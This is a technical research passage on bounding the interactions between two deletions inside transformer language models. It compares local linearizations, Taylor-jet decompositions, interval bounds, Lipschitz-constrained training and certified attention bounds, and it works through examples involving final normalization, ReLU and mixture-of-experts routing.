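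Another kind of linear description reproduces a model's output almost perfectly but is no better for predicting interactions. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) fixes each normalization scale, gate and attention weight at its value on a given prompt. The remaining operations are linear, so Golden can compute a matrix for each input token, multiply each token's vector by its matrix, and add the results to get the model's output. For Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, the relative error was about $10^{-6}$ in single precision. Golden notes that this match holds only at the prompt itself and not for inputs near it.

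The two-layer example shows why. The second layer squares the stream $x$, which equals 2 here. Golden's method would treat one factor of $x^2$ as the constant 2, which turns the layer into $2x$. The ordinary derivative instead gives the tangent line $4x-4$.

| Version of layer two | Output at 2 | Output at 1 | Interaction between the deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, $x^2$ | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| One factor held constant, $2x$ | 4 | 2 | 2 |
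| Tangent line, $4x-4$ | 4 | 0 | 4 |

All three versions agree on the intact network but give different interactions. A tiny error at one input is therefore no evidence that a linear description predicts the effect of a deletion.

The same problem affects methods that use higher-order polynomials. *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits a network into polynomial paths from input to output and a remainder that the paths miss. A jet is a Taylor polynomial, which approximates a function near one point from its derivatives there. The input to each block is a sum of earlier write-ins, and the method replaces the block's response to this sum with a weighted average of jets, each centred on one of the write-ins. Repeating this step through $L$ blocks can produce $2^L$ paths.

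Adding terms to an ordinary Taylor series usually improves the approximation near the centre. Here the remainder generally doesn't vanish as the order increases, because users choose the centres, which may be far from the actual stream. Chen and colleagues describe the expansions as rewrites of the computation that help with interpretation, not as approximations in the strict sense.

In experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models, the logits from the paths had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the model's own logits. This is weak evidence about the difference between two logits, because the pairs (20, 22) and (22, 20) have a cosine similarity of 0.995 even though their logit differences have opposite signs. In some of the experiments, the weights were also optimized to make the remainder small at the input in question, but a small remainder there is little evidence about its size after a deletion.

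Even an exact expansion would not make the effects additive. Chen and colleagues prove that first-order expansions are exact for residual networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, but the weights of the jets depend on the input. When a neuron receives a positive and a negative contribution, the one with the larger magnitude gets all the weight. A deletion can switch that weight from one path to another, so the interaction remains in the weights.

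### Bounds that hold over a region

A guarantee for a finite perturbation has to cover all the inputs that occur along the way. *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series* (Streeter and Dillon, 2022) presents AutoBound, an algorithm that does this. It computes the first terms of a Taylor polynomial exactly and replaces the last coefficient with an interval valid over a chosen region. It breaks the function into elementary operations, finds an interval for each, and combines the intervals with rules similar to those of automatic differentiation.

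One of their examples is $e^x/(2+x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. The algorithm first bounds the two parts around 0:

$$e^x=1+x+a\,x^2,\quad a\in[0.37,\,0.72],$$

$$\frac1{2+x}=\frac12-\frac x4+b\,x^2,\quad b\in[0.08,\,0.25].$$

Multiplying these and absorbing the higher powers of $x$ into the last term gives

$$\frac{e^x}{2+x}=\frac12+\frac x4+c\,x^2,\quad c\in[-0.14,\,0.70].$$

The older method applies interval arithmetic directly to the second derivative, which *Universal Majorization-Minimization Algorithms* (2023), a companion paper, describes as potentially very loose. For this function it gives $c\in[-2.64,\,4.04]$, an interval eight times as wide as AutoBound's. The actual values of $c$ lie between about 0.116 and 0.156, so AutoBound's interval is still 21 times as wide as necessary. Part of the excess arises because AutoBound treats $a$ and $b$ as independent, although $a$ is largest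 at $x=1$, where $b$ is smallest. A product of norms is loose for the same reason, but to a greater degree.

To bound an interaction this way, one would treat the readout as a function of the two perturbation strengths. Ordinary runs give $R_{00}$, $R_{10}$ and $R_{01}$, so any guaranteed interval for $R_{11}$ gives an interval of the same width for the interaction. Streeter and Dillon extend AutoBound to functions of many variables, but the applications they present are optimization, numerical integration and a sharper version of Jensen's inequality. If a single quotient loosens the bound by a factor of 21, the intervals could become very wide across a stack of transformer blocks.

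We may get a tighter bound if we multiply the intact run's Jacobians and bound only the deviations from them, as the loop transformation suggests. Suppose each block's Jacobian changes by at most $e$ in norm over the region. The product of the changed Jacobians expands into the product of the intact Jacobians, which we can compute exactly, plus terms that contain one or more changes. In the example with ten perpendicular directions, the product of the Jacobians over any run of consecutive intact layers has norm at most 10, so the norms of all the terms add up to at most $10\,(1+10e)^{10}$.

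| Change in each Jacobian, $e$ | Bound from the expansion | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26 | $1.0\times10^{10}$ |
| 0.1 | 10,240 | $1.1\times10^{10}$ |
| 1 | $2.6\times10^{11}$ | $2.6\times10^{10}$ |

The expansion is far better when the Jacobians hardly change, and worse when they change by 1. We can bound $e$ by multiplying a block's curvature constant by the distance the perturbations move its input. Loose curvature constants do compound in this calculation, and a constant that is 100 times too large could move us from the first row of the table to the last.

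### Error terms as a measure of interaction

A compact proof establishes an upper limit on a model's loss with less computation than running the model on every input. A good explanation of the model should make the proof shorter or the limit tighter, so the looseness of the limit is evidence about the quality of the explanation. One proposal applies this idea to crosscoders, which represent the activations of all layers together as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.

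If the effects of the features added, a proof could cover them one or two at a time, and the number of runs would grow with the square of the number of features. Where the effects don't add, the proof must include an error term. The proposal is to rank the interactions between features by the size of these terms.

For ReLU neurons, the error is the difference between $\max(0,a+b)$ and $\max(0,a)+\max(0,b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are two features' contributions to a neuron's input. It is zero when $a$ and $b$ have the same sign, and otherwise equals the smaller of $|a|$ and $|b|$. For contributions of 3 and −1, the neuron outputs 2 instead of 3, an error of 1. A pair of features can therefore interact strongly at a neuron only if both contribute a lot to its input. For attention, the corresponding assumption is that a head behaves as if only its strongest feature were present, and the error measures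 how far the head departs from this.

A large error term can also mean that the proof is loose at that point, so the ranking is best used to choose which pairs to test directly. A small error term is more informative because it limits how large the interaction can be.

### Training networks to have small gains

Researchers can also train a network so that even the simple product of norms stays small. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) limits the operator norm of every weight matrix throughout training. One of its methods, spectral normalization, divides a matrix by its norm. Another, spectral soft cap, applies a polynomial that shrinks the matrix's largest stretching factors and barely changes the small ones. Spectral soft cap relies on the Muon optimizer, whose updates have a known maximum norm, so that the cap can undo any excess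 after each step.

They also remove layer normalization and adopt Large and colleagues' scaling of attention scores and residual branches. To compute the overall bound, they first bound the size of the activations at each layer, then use these bounds to bound the gain of attention. They measure each change by its largest root-mean-square size at any token.

A three-layer model with a gain below 2 predicted 60% of tokens correctly on Shakespeare's text. Its loss was 1.29, lower than a published baseline's 1.47, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. The results were much less favourable for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text.

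| Limit on weight norms | Bound on the gain | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard baseline) | Infinite | 39.4% | 3.28 |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 5.05 |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 3.57 |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 3.28 |

The model with a gain of at most 10 gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 0.6%, compared with 3.8% for the baseline. A model that matched the baseline needed four times as much training text, and its bound was too large to be useful. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, that model's largest activation was 160, while the baseline's was 148,480. Activation sizes don't measure the gain directly, but they suggest that the model operates far from the worst case the bound allows.

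A model with gains of 1 throughout would suit interaction bounds well, but at this scale it would be a much worse language model. The method also can't tighten bounds for GPT-2, Qwen or any other model already trained without such limits.

### Certified bounds for transformers in 2026

Some recent work proves bounds that need to hold only for a restricted set of inputs. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) constructs a deep transformer whose layers resemble steps of gradient descent, and proves that on a bounded set of inputs its gain is at most 1 when one token changes and the context stays fixed. When the context changes, the gain is finite but can be larger than 1. A perturbation in an early layer of a language model usually changes both the token and its context, so the limit of 1 would not be enough to bound its effect.

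*Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) derives a local bound for multi-head attention that depends on the actual attention weights. The bound applies to the largest change at any token. For bounded inputs, the paper also gives a limit that doesn't grow with prompt length. The bound still depends explicitly on the model's width and weight norms. The experiments cover only the first 2,000 training updates of one model configuration, and the paper leaves to future work root-mean-square normalization and grouped-query attention, both of which Qwen2.5 uses.

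Image classifiers are a practical test of how tight such bounds are. A certificate guarantees that no change to the image below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer. With the usual Euclidean norm, this size is the gap between the two highest scores divided by $\sqrt2$ times the gain, so a gain bound that is 100 times too large makes the certified size 100 times smaller. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older architecture without attention. They consider gain limits in transformers more useful for stabilizing training than for certification.

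## What is missing from a bound for a whole transformer?

The chaining rules are enough to write down a bound on the interaction between two layers of a pretrained language model, all the way to the logits, but the bound's constants are a problem. Some have only very loose proven values, few have been checked numerically on a real model, and all must hold at every partial strength of the two perturbations.

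### The assembled inequality

Suppose we perturb one component in block $p$ and another in a later block $q$, and the readout is the difference between two logits. Let $w$ be the length of the difference between the two matching rows of the output matrix, and let $\nu$ and $\kappa$ be the gain and curvature constant of the final normalization. Chaining every stage gives

$$|I|\le w\,\|a\|\,G_{\text{between}}\Big[\nu L_\mu G_{\text{after}}+\nu M G_q K+\kappa M G_q G_{\text{after}}^2\Big],$$

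$$K=\sum_{m>q}\Lambda_m\Big(\prod_{q<i<m}G_i\Big)^2\prod_{i>m}G_i .$$

As before, $\|a\|$ is the size of the earlier change. $M$ is the largest size of what the later perturbation removes, and $L_\mu$ is the gain of what it removes. Block $i$ has gain $G_i$ and curvature constant $\Lambda_i$. $G_{\text{between}}$ is the product of the gains between $p$ and $q$, and $G_{\text{after}}$ is the product of the gains after $q$.

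The bracket has one term each for the moving write-in, the curvature of the later blocks, and the curvature of the final normalization.

If the later component is a head, $L_\mu$ takes more work than the gain of the head alone. Deleting the head also changes what its block's MLP adds, and this response depends on the input too. With $h$ for the head's write-in and $L_h$ for its gain, the product rule gives

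$$L_\mu\le(1+L_{\text{MLP}})L_h+\Lambda_{\text{MLP}}\|h\|(1+L_{\text{attn}}).$$

For example, suppose a head has a write-in of size 1 and a gain of 0.1. Suppose also that the attention in its block has a gain of 0.2, and the MLP has a gain of 0.25 and a curvature constant of 0.1. Then the upper bound on $L_\mu$ is 0.245, more than twice the head's gain.

### The state of each factor

Published chains of bounds cover parts of this inequality. *ROAD* (2026), a paper on one-step distillation, bounds the first derivative of a stack of pre-normalized blocks followed by a final root-mean-square normalization and a linear map to logits. It covers the right sequence of stages but lacks the curvature terms. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* bounds the gain of a complete layer with LayerNorm, including the query path. Extending this gain bound to Qwen2.5 looks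 straightforward. The derivative of root-mean-square normalization replaces that of LayerNorm, and the single-head bound still holds for each head when heads share key and value matrices. Qwen2.5's biases need an extra term.

*BlockCert* (2025) combines the constants of individual blocks into a bound for a whole model and proves the combination rule in the proof checker Lean. The rule uses the blocks' Lipschitz constants, but for real transformers *BlockCert* assumes the Lipschitz property. It certifies local gains only for selected MLPs of the small model TinyLlama. Its error bounds apply to inputs like those it traced, but a deletion can produce activations unlike any in an ordinary run.

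| Factor | Proved | Checked on a pretrained model | Still absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the earlier change | Exact | One run and one extra MLP evaluation give it | Nothing |
| Gain of attention | Yes, for normalized inputs | Khemais: earlier tokens only, 12 sites in Qwen2.5 | A check that includes the query path |
| Gain of the MLP | Yes | *BlockCert*: selected TinyLlama MLPs | A check across whole models |
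| Product of gains across blocks | Yes, by the chain rule | None known | A multi-layer test |
| Size and gain of the later write-in | Yes, given the constants of its block | None known | Values for a real head |
| Curvature of the MLP | Yes | None known; Khemais checked small task-specific networks | A tighter constant |
| Curvature of attention | Yes, but it grows with the square of the scores | None known | A constant small enough to use |
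| Final normalization | Yes | None known | Its largest derivatives over the whole range |
| Readout | Exact | The output matrix gives it | Nothing |

As of early December 2026, no follow-up to Khemais's July paper appears to have completed the chain. Recent work has measured interactions instead of bounding them. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) estimates pair effects from Hessian-vector products. Its test system has 64 components and four known effects. One is an interaction between two components that have no first-order effect, so a method that measures only first-order effects cannot find it. The test shows that second derivatives can recover this interaction in a system built for the purpose, but it gives no upper limit on interactions in a real model.

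The transport test on GPT-2 small leaves out the moving write-in, so it provides a target for the last two terms of the inequality. The contrasts that Kadu and colleagues measured were typically around a hundredth of a logit. In the replication, the contrast exceeded ten times the noise level in all 281 analysed combinations of head pair and prompt, so it was not just numerical noise. A bound of several logits on these two terms would be correct but hundreds of times too large.

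### The missing multi-layer test

In Khemais's Qwen2.5 measurements, deleting a head and an MLP on the Sarah and Tom prompt gave an interaction of 0.117 logits. Two blocks lie between the head and the MLP, and six follow the MLP. A full test of the chain would need the gains of the two blocks in between, as well as the curvature of the six later blocks and the final normalization. Khemais did not compare the measured interaction with a product of the two blocks' gains, and he expects such a product to be loose.

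The simplest way to complete the chain is to use constants that hold for every input, as *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* and *ROAD* do for normalization. The gain of normalization is then at most $\gamma_{\max}/\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is 1,000 for scales of 1 and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$. If attention and the MLP each had a gain of 1 with respect to their normalized inputs, a block's gain could reach $1001^2$, or about a million. Over the eight blocks between and after Khemais's two components, the bound would be about $10^{48}$. If stream entries instead have a typical size of 1, the same calculation gives a gain of 4 per block and about 65,000 over eight blocks.

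A valid bound that is small enough to be useful therefore has to be local. But constants computed on the intact run are not enough, because the perturbations move the activations away from their values in that run.

### Constants that hold for partial perturbations

The derivatives of a normalization grow as the norm of the residual stream shrinks. With two perturbations, the norm may be smallest when both are present, or at some intermediate strength if their effects partly cancel.

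The six-block example from the discussion of depth shows how much this can matter. After the last block, the changes from the two deletions had sizes of at most 7.59 and 3.38, and the bound on the interaction was 4.94. Suppose a final root-mean-square normalization with equal scales follows, the intact stream has length 20, and at that length the normalization neither stretches nor shrinks small changes perpendicular to the stream. Using the normalization's curvature at the intact stream raises the bound to 6.4. But the two changes could shorten the stream to 9.0, where the normalization's gain is 2.2 times as large and its curvature 4.9 times as large. This raises the bound to 18.2. The interaction also can't exceed the sum of the largest possible sizes of the later deletion's effect with and without the earlier deletion, which gives a smaller limit of 14.9.

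A perturbation can also change the attention weights. Khemais's local bound for one token is proportional to the attention it receives in the intact run. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large once the token's score rises by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. A token with a weight of 0.001 gets half of the attention after its score rises by 6.9, which makes the value path 500 times as strong as in the intact run. The same paper finds that a learned steering direction can cause such a change where patching a whole state does not, so the risk depends on the kind of perturbation.

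For a whole attention layer, allowing for any attention pattern may cost less. The bound in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* contains a factor

$$\theta(p)=4\max_S p(S)\,(1-p(S)),$$

where $S$ is any set of tokens and $p(S)$ is their total attention. The factor is 1 if some set receives exactly half of the attention, and 0 if one token receives all of it. The attention weights at intermediate strengths are unknown, so a bound over a region has to set $\theta=1$. In three training runs of a model with 774 million parameters, the median was at least 0.995 at every sampled layer and checkpoint, so this replacement cost almost nothing for half of the attention rows. It matters more for rows dominated by one token. These runs covered only early training, and heads in a finished model may concentrate more.

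A bound is not guaranteed to hold if its constant is estimated from a few intermediate strengths rather than proven. Zhang and Wang evaluated the Hessian at three points along the path of a single patch to estimate how fast it changes, then used the estimate to bound the error of the second-order approximation. The bound failed for 18% of component-prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 5% in Gemma-2-2B. With two perturbations, the strengths vary over a square instead of a line, so a few samples are more likely to miss the largest value.

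### The final normalization

Unlike Khemais's small networks, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 normalize the residual stream before applying the output matrix, so the logit difference is not a linear function of the stream. Two components can therefore interact even if neither affects the other's input and neither writes in the direction of the readout.

For example, let the final stream be $(3,4,12)$, where one component wrote the 4 and another the 12. The normalization divides the stream by its length, and the readout is the first entry of the result.

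| Deleted | Final stream | Length | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 4, 12) | 13 | 0.231 |
| First component | (3, 0, 12) | 12.37 | 0.243 |
| Second component | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 0.600 |
| Both | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 1.000 |

The separate effects add up to 0.381, but the joint effect is 0.769, so the interaction is +0.388. Deleting the 4 has little effect while the 12 accounts for most of the stream's length, but a much larger effect once the 12 has been deleted.

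The final normalization also changes the relation between the interaction and the frozen-activation gap. With a linear readout, the joint gap equals the two single gaps plus the interaction. If the frozen predictions pass through a final normalization, they no longer add, and the equation becomes

$$\text{joint gap}=\text{gap}_1+\text{gap}_2+I-I_{\text{frozen}},$$

where $I_{\text{frozen}}$ is the double difference of the frozen predictions. In the example above, no other component responds to the deletions, so all three gaps are 0 and $I_{\text{frozen}}=I=0.388$. Researchers can restore the original equation by holding the normalization's scale at its intact value in the predictions. The effect of rescaling then appears in the gaps.

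Khemais's three interactions on Qwen2.5 remain valid because he computed them from true readouts. His decomposition into same-block and cross-layer terms does not apply without the correction. His bound for a block that feeds directly into a linear readout does not apply to any block of a model like Qwen2.5, since even the last block feeds into a normalization.

The final normalization bounds the interaction. The normalized vector has length at most $\sqrt d\,\gamma_{\max}$, so every readout lies between $-w\sqrt d\,\gamma_{\max}$ and $w\sqrt d\,\gamma_{\max}$. The interaction is therefore at most $4w\sqrt d\,\gamma_{\max}$, however large the chained gains are. This bound is too large to justify adding the effects of the two perturbations, but it is far tighter than $10^{48}$.

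### Where smoothness fails

The inequality assumes that every block's Jacobian changes at a limited rate. Second derivatives need not exist everywhere. For two fixed changes $a$ and $b$ to the stream $z$, we can write

$$I=\int_0^1\big[D\Psi(z+ta+b)-D\Psi(z+ta)\big]\,a\,dt ,$$

where $\Psi$ is the map from the stream to the readout. The two Jacobians differ by at most $\Lambda\|b\|$, so $|I|\le\Lambda\|a\|\|b\|$. This covers the squared ReLU, $\max(0,x)^2$, whose slope is continuous although its second derivative jumps from 0 to 2.

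Ordinary ReLU is different because its slope jumps at zero, so the integral of the mixed derivative misses interactions that come from crossing that point. Petrov and colleagues set ReLU's second derivative to zero in their Hessian of a transformer block, which is correct at almost every point but misses these interactions. A curvature bound also fails. For example, if a neuron's input is 0 and two perturbations change it by 0.1 and −0.1, the interaction is −0.1. Halving both changes halves the interaction, but would reduce a curvature bound to a quarter of its value.

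GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 use smooth activation functions, so ReLU is not an obstacle for them. Many recent language models have a more serious problem because their MLPs are sparse mixtures of experts, in which a router scores several small networks (the experts) and runs only the $k$ with the highest scores. In *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe such a layer as smooth while the selected set stays the same. The output can jump when a selected and an unselected expert have equal scores. In one layer of an image classifier with 32 experts, they moved the input across such a tie in ever smaller steps, and the difference in output did not shrink to zero.

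At a jump, tiny perturbations can cause a large interaction. Suppose the router runs only the expert with the highest score. The top expert always outputs 0, and its score is 0.001 higher than that of the runner-up, which always outputs 10. If each perturbation reduces this lead by 0.0006, either one alone changes nothing, but both together change the output from 0 to 10. The interaction is 10, and no bound proportional to the sizes of the perturbations can cover such cases.

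| Result | Jacobian changes at a limited rate | ReLU | Top-$k$ routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double difference from four runs | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Bound from gains alone | Holds | Holds | Only with fixed experts |
| Bound from curvature | Holds | Fails | Only with fixed, smooth experts |
| Integral of the mixed derivative | Holds | Fails | Only with fixed, smooth experts |

To bound the interaction in a mixture of experts, we can bound it in a second network that always uses the experts chosen in the intact run. If the actual model chooses the same experts in all four runs, both networks have the same four readouts and therefore the same interaction. The bound then applies to the actual model too, even if it would choose different experts at some intermediate perturbation strength.

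The router's scores can guarantee this without the joint run. The difference between two experts' scores changes by at most the distance the router's input moves times the length of the difference between their weight vectors. If one expert's score leads by 0.5 and the weight difference has length 2, the input must move by at least 0.25 before the experts can switch. The condition must hold for every token in every affected layer, and a long prompt has many tokens where it could fail.

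Tran Huu and colleagues also propose phasing in experts whose scores are close to the threshold. This removes the jumps but does not give a curvature constant, because the $k$-th highest score, which sets the threshold, still has a kink wherever $k$-th place passes from one selected expert to another.

### Why the sign is hard to predict

A bound on the size of the interaction puts the joint effect in a range centered on the sum of the separate effects. If two deletions lower the readout by 2 each and the interaction is at most 0.5, the joint deletion lowers it by between 3.5 and 4.5. This determines the direction of the joint effect, but not whether the deletions reinforce each other or partly cancel.

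The separate effects alone don't determine this either. In both networks below, the intact readout is 5, and each deletion on its own lowers it to 3.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the original stream | 2 | 0 |
| Direct contribution of the earlier component | 1 | 3 |
| Later component's own contribution | 1 | 3 |
| Change in the later component due to the earlier one | +1 | −1 |
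| Readout with both deleted | 2 | 0 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 |

The sign of the interaction depends on whether the earlier component strengthens or weakens the later one, which deleting each component alone doesn't show. The moving write-in term depends on direction in the same way, so Khemais expects no simple rule for the sign.

The rule that the interaction has the same sign as the sum of the separate effects held for two of his three Qwen2.5 pairs. It failed for the pair Sarah and Tom, where the joint drop was smaller than the sum. This is weak evidence for the rule, since random guessing would get at least two of three right half of the time.

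Computing the mixed derivative at the intact network takes the directions into account, but its sign can change as the perturbations grow. To guarantee the sign, we need a limit on that change. Let $D$ be the mixed derivative at the intact network, and suppose it changes at a rate of at most $K_1$ as the earlier perturbation grows and $K_2$ as the later one grows. Averaging over all strengths gives

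$$|I-D|\le\tfrac12(K_1+K_2).$$

In the two-layer example with the square, $D=4$, $K_1=2$ and $K_2=0$, so the interaction must lie between 3 and 5, and is therefore positive. Its actual value is 3. For a transformer, $K_1$ and $K_2$ require bounds on third derivatives. These bounds grow even faster with depth than curvature bounds, because they contain cubes of the gains.
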